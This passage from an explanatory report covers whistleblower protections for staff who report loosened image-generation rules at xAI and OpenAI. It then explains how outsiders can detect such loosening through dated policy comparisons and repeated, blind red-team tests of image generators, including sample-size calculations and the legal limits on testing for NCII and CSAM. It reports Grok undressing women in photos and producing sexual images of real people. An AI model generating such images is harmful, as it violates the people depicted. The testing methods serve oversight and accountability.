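California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, so Kim's internal complaints could be protected even though he never went to a regulator. He also relies on section 98.6 of the code, which since 2024 has presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected complaint. xAI dismissed him three days after he briefed Musk, but it can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason.

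The law protects an employee only if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking a law. Someone who reported that Grok was producing CSAM would have a strong claim, but someone who objected to adult text in ChatGPT, or to a lower threshold for bikini pictures, might be criticising a lawful decision. OpenAI could therefore dismiss an employee for opposing adult mode without necessarily breaking this law, though it denies having done so.

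Kim's complaint suggests a way around that limit. He argues, among other things, that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. An employee who knew that a company was advertising protections its image tool lacked could make a similar argument, even if the images themselves were legal. Virginia and Oregon already base their lawsuits over Grok on claims of deception.

Winning the lawsuit would not necessarily let Kim change Grok. He asks for damages, legal costs and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, but he does not specifically ask the court to give him his job back or to order new safeguards.

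California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable models, adds narrower protection for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It took effect in January 2026, after Kim's dismissal. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Sexual images of real people do not fit that definition, even in large numbers. Employees can also report breaches of the law's requirements, but those mainly concern catastrophic risk too.

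New York's general law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader in that it also protects an employee who reasonably believes a practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. A court would have to decide whether non-consensual intimate images pose such a danger. The RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, takes effect in January 2027 and focuses on severe harm, so it is unlikely to help much with image abuse.

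EU law offers the clearest protection for people who report image abuse. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn of through their work, and since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. The Act's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or CSAM applies from 2 December 2026, after which an engineer in the EU who reports that an image generator lacks adequate safeguards should be protected. Kim worked in California, and an American engineer at xAI could not normally rely on the directive.

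Contracts can discourage people from speaking even where the law protects them. Vox reported in May 2024, days after Leike resigned, that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from those terms.

People who go to the press have less protection than those who report to a regulator. California's section 1102.5 generally does not cover disclosures to journalists, and the EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when official reports have failed or the danger is imminent. Some of the people who told Siddiqui and colleagues about xAI's labelling changes and X's ignored warnings asked for anonymity because they feared professional retribution.

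## How can an outsider tell that image rules have been loosened?

Employees who know that a company has loosened its image rules often cannot say so openly, so outsiders have to rely on the company's published documents and on tests of its tool. Documents can reveal what the company intended, but outsiders have to test the tool to establish what it does. The most convincing evidence is a dated change in the documents, followed soon by a measured rise in how often the tool complies with requests.

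### Comparing documents

Outsiders can easily compare versions of an acceptable use policy because the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many web pages, but the comparison can miss a problem or suggest a loosening that hasn't happened. xAI's policy banned pornographic likenesses throughout the weeks when Grok was undressing women. OpenAI's 2026 policy seems to lack the earlier line on photorealistic likenesses, but in September 2026 the company still counted convincing deepfakes of real people as violations. A deleted line is weak evidence of loosening by itself, but it is a good reason to test the tool.

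xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which records the date and wording of each edit, so an outsider can find the day a sentence appeared. But the record has had at least one gap, and a change to an image filter may not appear in it.

System cards provide numbers. OpenAI ran the same prompts on ChatGPT Images 2.5 and its predecessor, so a reader can compare the results directly. Figures from different cards are harder to compare, because OpenAI can change the prompts or the scoring between them. A card also describes the product at launch, so it won't show any later loosening.

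Marketing is the best evidence that a company meant to permit something. When xAI offered a setting called "spicy", the name made clear that it allowed sexual content. But companies do not advertise what they let through by neglect, and xAI never announced that Grok would undress strangers in photos. Job advertisements and staff exits are much weaker evidence, because each can have several explanations.

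The three companies differ in what they publish about their image tools.

| Document | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot's system prompt | No, but it publishes general rules for its models' behaviour | No | Yes, with gaps |
| Card for image models | Yes, with test results | Yes, but brief | None known for Grok Imagine |

### What the law requires companies to disclose

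Companies publish most of this by choice, but California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include any general restrictions on the model's use. The law covers an image generator only if it is part of a model trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and changing a filter's threshold would probably not require a new report. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to summarise their training data and any cleaning of it. A summary might reveal that a company had stopped removing sexual images, but it can be too vague to show this.

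In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about significant changes to their terms. This rule covers the social network X but not necessarily a separate image app. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, while the more detailed technical documentation goes to regulators.

Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover many chatbots in early 2026. That February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to them, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to do this through secondary legislation.

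Baroness Kidron and other members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment, published in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, that would have required providers to assess whether their services could create child abuse images. Those regulated by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days. The offence of making or possessing a child abuse image generator in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) includes no such duty. Even the amendment would not have required providers to inform the public.

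None of these laws requires a company to publish its filter thresholds or the share of requests it refuses, so outsiders who want those numbers have to measure them.

### A repeated test

A tester sends the tool a fixed set of requests, then sends the same set again after a suspected change. The set should include forbidden requests, borderline ones and plainly harmless ones. If the tool fails on the harmless requests too, the cause is probably a fault or an overloaded server rather than a stricter rule. The tester should keep the set private so that the company cannot tune its filters to it.

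The number of requests depends on the size of the change that the tester wants to detect. If p₁ is the old compliance rate, p₂ the new one and p̄ their average, the number needed for each version is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing had changed, the test would show a false difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real change of this size four times in five.

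For a rise from 20% to 40%, p̄ is 0.3. The first term in the brackets is 1.27 and the second is 0.53. The square of their sum is about 3.25, and dividing by 0.04 gives 81.2, so the tester needs 82 requests for each version.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more requests. A rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 requests per version, and a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. A newspaper can therefore detect the collapse of a filter in an afternoon, but only the company may be able to detect a small increase in what a good filter lets through. Reuters' two rounds of tests on Grok were too small to confirm that compliance fell between them. That would have taken about 130 requests per round.

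The formula assumes two separate sets of requests. Reusing the same set usually makes the test more sensitive, because the tester can see which answers changed. Suppose a tool complied with 16 of 82 requests before a change and 33 afterwards. If 17 requests switched from refusal to compliance and none switched the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be about one in 65,000.

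### Scoring the pictures

The people who score the images should not know which version made them. Someone who expects Grok to have become worse may see a borderline bikini picture as sexual if it has the later date. The tester can prevent this by mixing the images from both rounds and removing dates, file names and watermarks. At least two people should score each picture under the same written rule, because if the rule changes, the scores may change even when the tool has not.

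Song and colleagues built their benchmark with a method that would suit outside testers. They had three AI models record facts about each picture, such as which body parts were exposed, and then applied the written policy to those facts automatically. All three models agreed on 97.5% of about 476,000 factual entries, though they could still all be wrong. A tester could later apply a stricter definition without scoring the pictures again.

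Automated judges are less reliable than people when they have to apply the policy themselves, so human scorers are worth paying for in a test of a few hundred images.

The measured rate of harmful images can depend more on the judge, the tool that scores the images, than on the generator. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available image generators, two of them with added safety training. For one set of attempts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the rate was 50% when scored by Google's Gemma 3, 43% by LLaVA Guard and 1.3% by Google's SafeSearch. All three judges gave lower rates for the two generators with safety training. This suggests that a poor judge can still be used to compare generators if the same judge scores them all, but a single percentage means little unless the reader knows which judge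 produced it.

That study compared different generators at a single point in time. OpenAI has compared successive versions of its own tool, and Reuters tested Grok twice, though without blind scoring. No independent group appears to have published a blind test of one commercial image generator across several versions.

### What spoils the comparison

A company's image limits can differ between its products, between free and paid accounts, and between countries. In January 2026 Grok's public account on X became stricter while its app still undressed people in images, so a tester who used X in the first round and the app in the second would have wrongly concluded that the rules had been loosened. A tester needs to keep the product, account type and location the same in both rounds and record them with every image.

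A company may restrict a user who has sent dozens of forbidden requests, which would make the tool look stricter in the second round. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations may also answer differently. Using several accounts, each for only some of the requests, would reduce both problems, if the company's terms allow it.

Image generators also start from random noise, so the same request can produce a clothed figure once and a half-naked one the next time. Repeating each request gives a steadier estimate, but the attempts are not independent. If attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.5, five attempts at each of 82 requests produce 410 images but only about as much information as 137 separate requests. Testers therefore learn more by adding new requests than by repeating the same ones.

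Companies often change filters without announcing it and usually withdraw the old version, so a tester who starts after the scandal has nothing to compare with. Stable Diffusion is an exception, since anyone can still run old copies. For other generators, testers need to run the same set of prompts regularly, perhaps every month, before anyone suspects a change. They could also use an old copy of Stable Diffusion as a control, because if their scores for the unchanged model rise, the scorers have become stricter.

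Twelve regular tests, each an independent comparison at the 5% level, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if the company changed nothing. Dividing the 5% by 12 solves this but raises the number of requests needed from 82 to about 143. Another approach, which needs fewer requests, is to repeat the test with new ones immediately after a first alarm.

Even a clear rise in the share of test requests that succeed does not show why it happened. The company may have relaxed a rule, replaced the model, or broken a filter by accident. If the requests are plain and unchanged, the tester can at least rule out a new trick by users. Determining whether the company intended the change requires internal documents or an account from someone involved.

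### Legal limits on testing

Testers checking for NCII should only depict adults who have agreed to it. In England and Wales, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent is a crime under a law that Mondaq dates to 6 February 2026. The Reuters reporters posed as strangers to one another, so they could test whether Grok respected a refusal even though everyone shown had actually consented.

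Testers cannot check for CSAM in the same way, because no child can consent and the picture is illegal. British law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph like a real photograph, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025) warned that testers could commit an offence even by making such an image inadvertently. Even a tester who expects a refusal is therefore taking a serious risk, since the test is only informative if the tool might comply.

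Testers have to use substitute tests. They can give the tool an ordinary photograph of a child, with permission, and ask for a harmless edit, such as a new background, to see whether a company that promised to block all edits of children still does so. They can also check whether a tool draws ordinary pictures of children and, separately, sexual pictures of invented adults. A tool that does both has the abilities needed to produce CSAM, though its filters may still block it. Analysts can also study images users have already published, as CCDH did.

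These substitutes cannot show how often a tool would make CSAM on request, and companies face the same obstacle. The UK Home Office wrote in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII, or took a significant legal risk by doing so. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against the relevant criminal charges. That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the defence does not exist until ministers make the regulations and both Houses approve them. This does not appear to have happened. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* still describes the defence as a power for ministers to use.

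The scheme will not be open to every outsider. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers said they would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. The regulations can set conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Journalists would also need authorisation, which is reasonable given the material but makes a surprise test by the press unlikely.

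The list of offences that the defence can cover is also incomplete. It includes creating or requesting intimate images of adults, so an authorised tester could examine undressing tools. But as the Act stood in August 2026, the list omitted two new offences of possessing pornographic images, one for images of sex between relatives and the other for images of sexual activity with someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. Both took effect on 6 November and cover realistic AI images, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). Unless ministers add them to the list, anyone testing for such images would have to persuade a court that they had a "legitimate reason" for possessing them.
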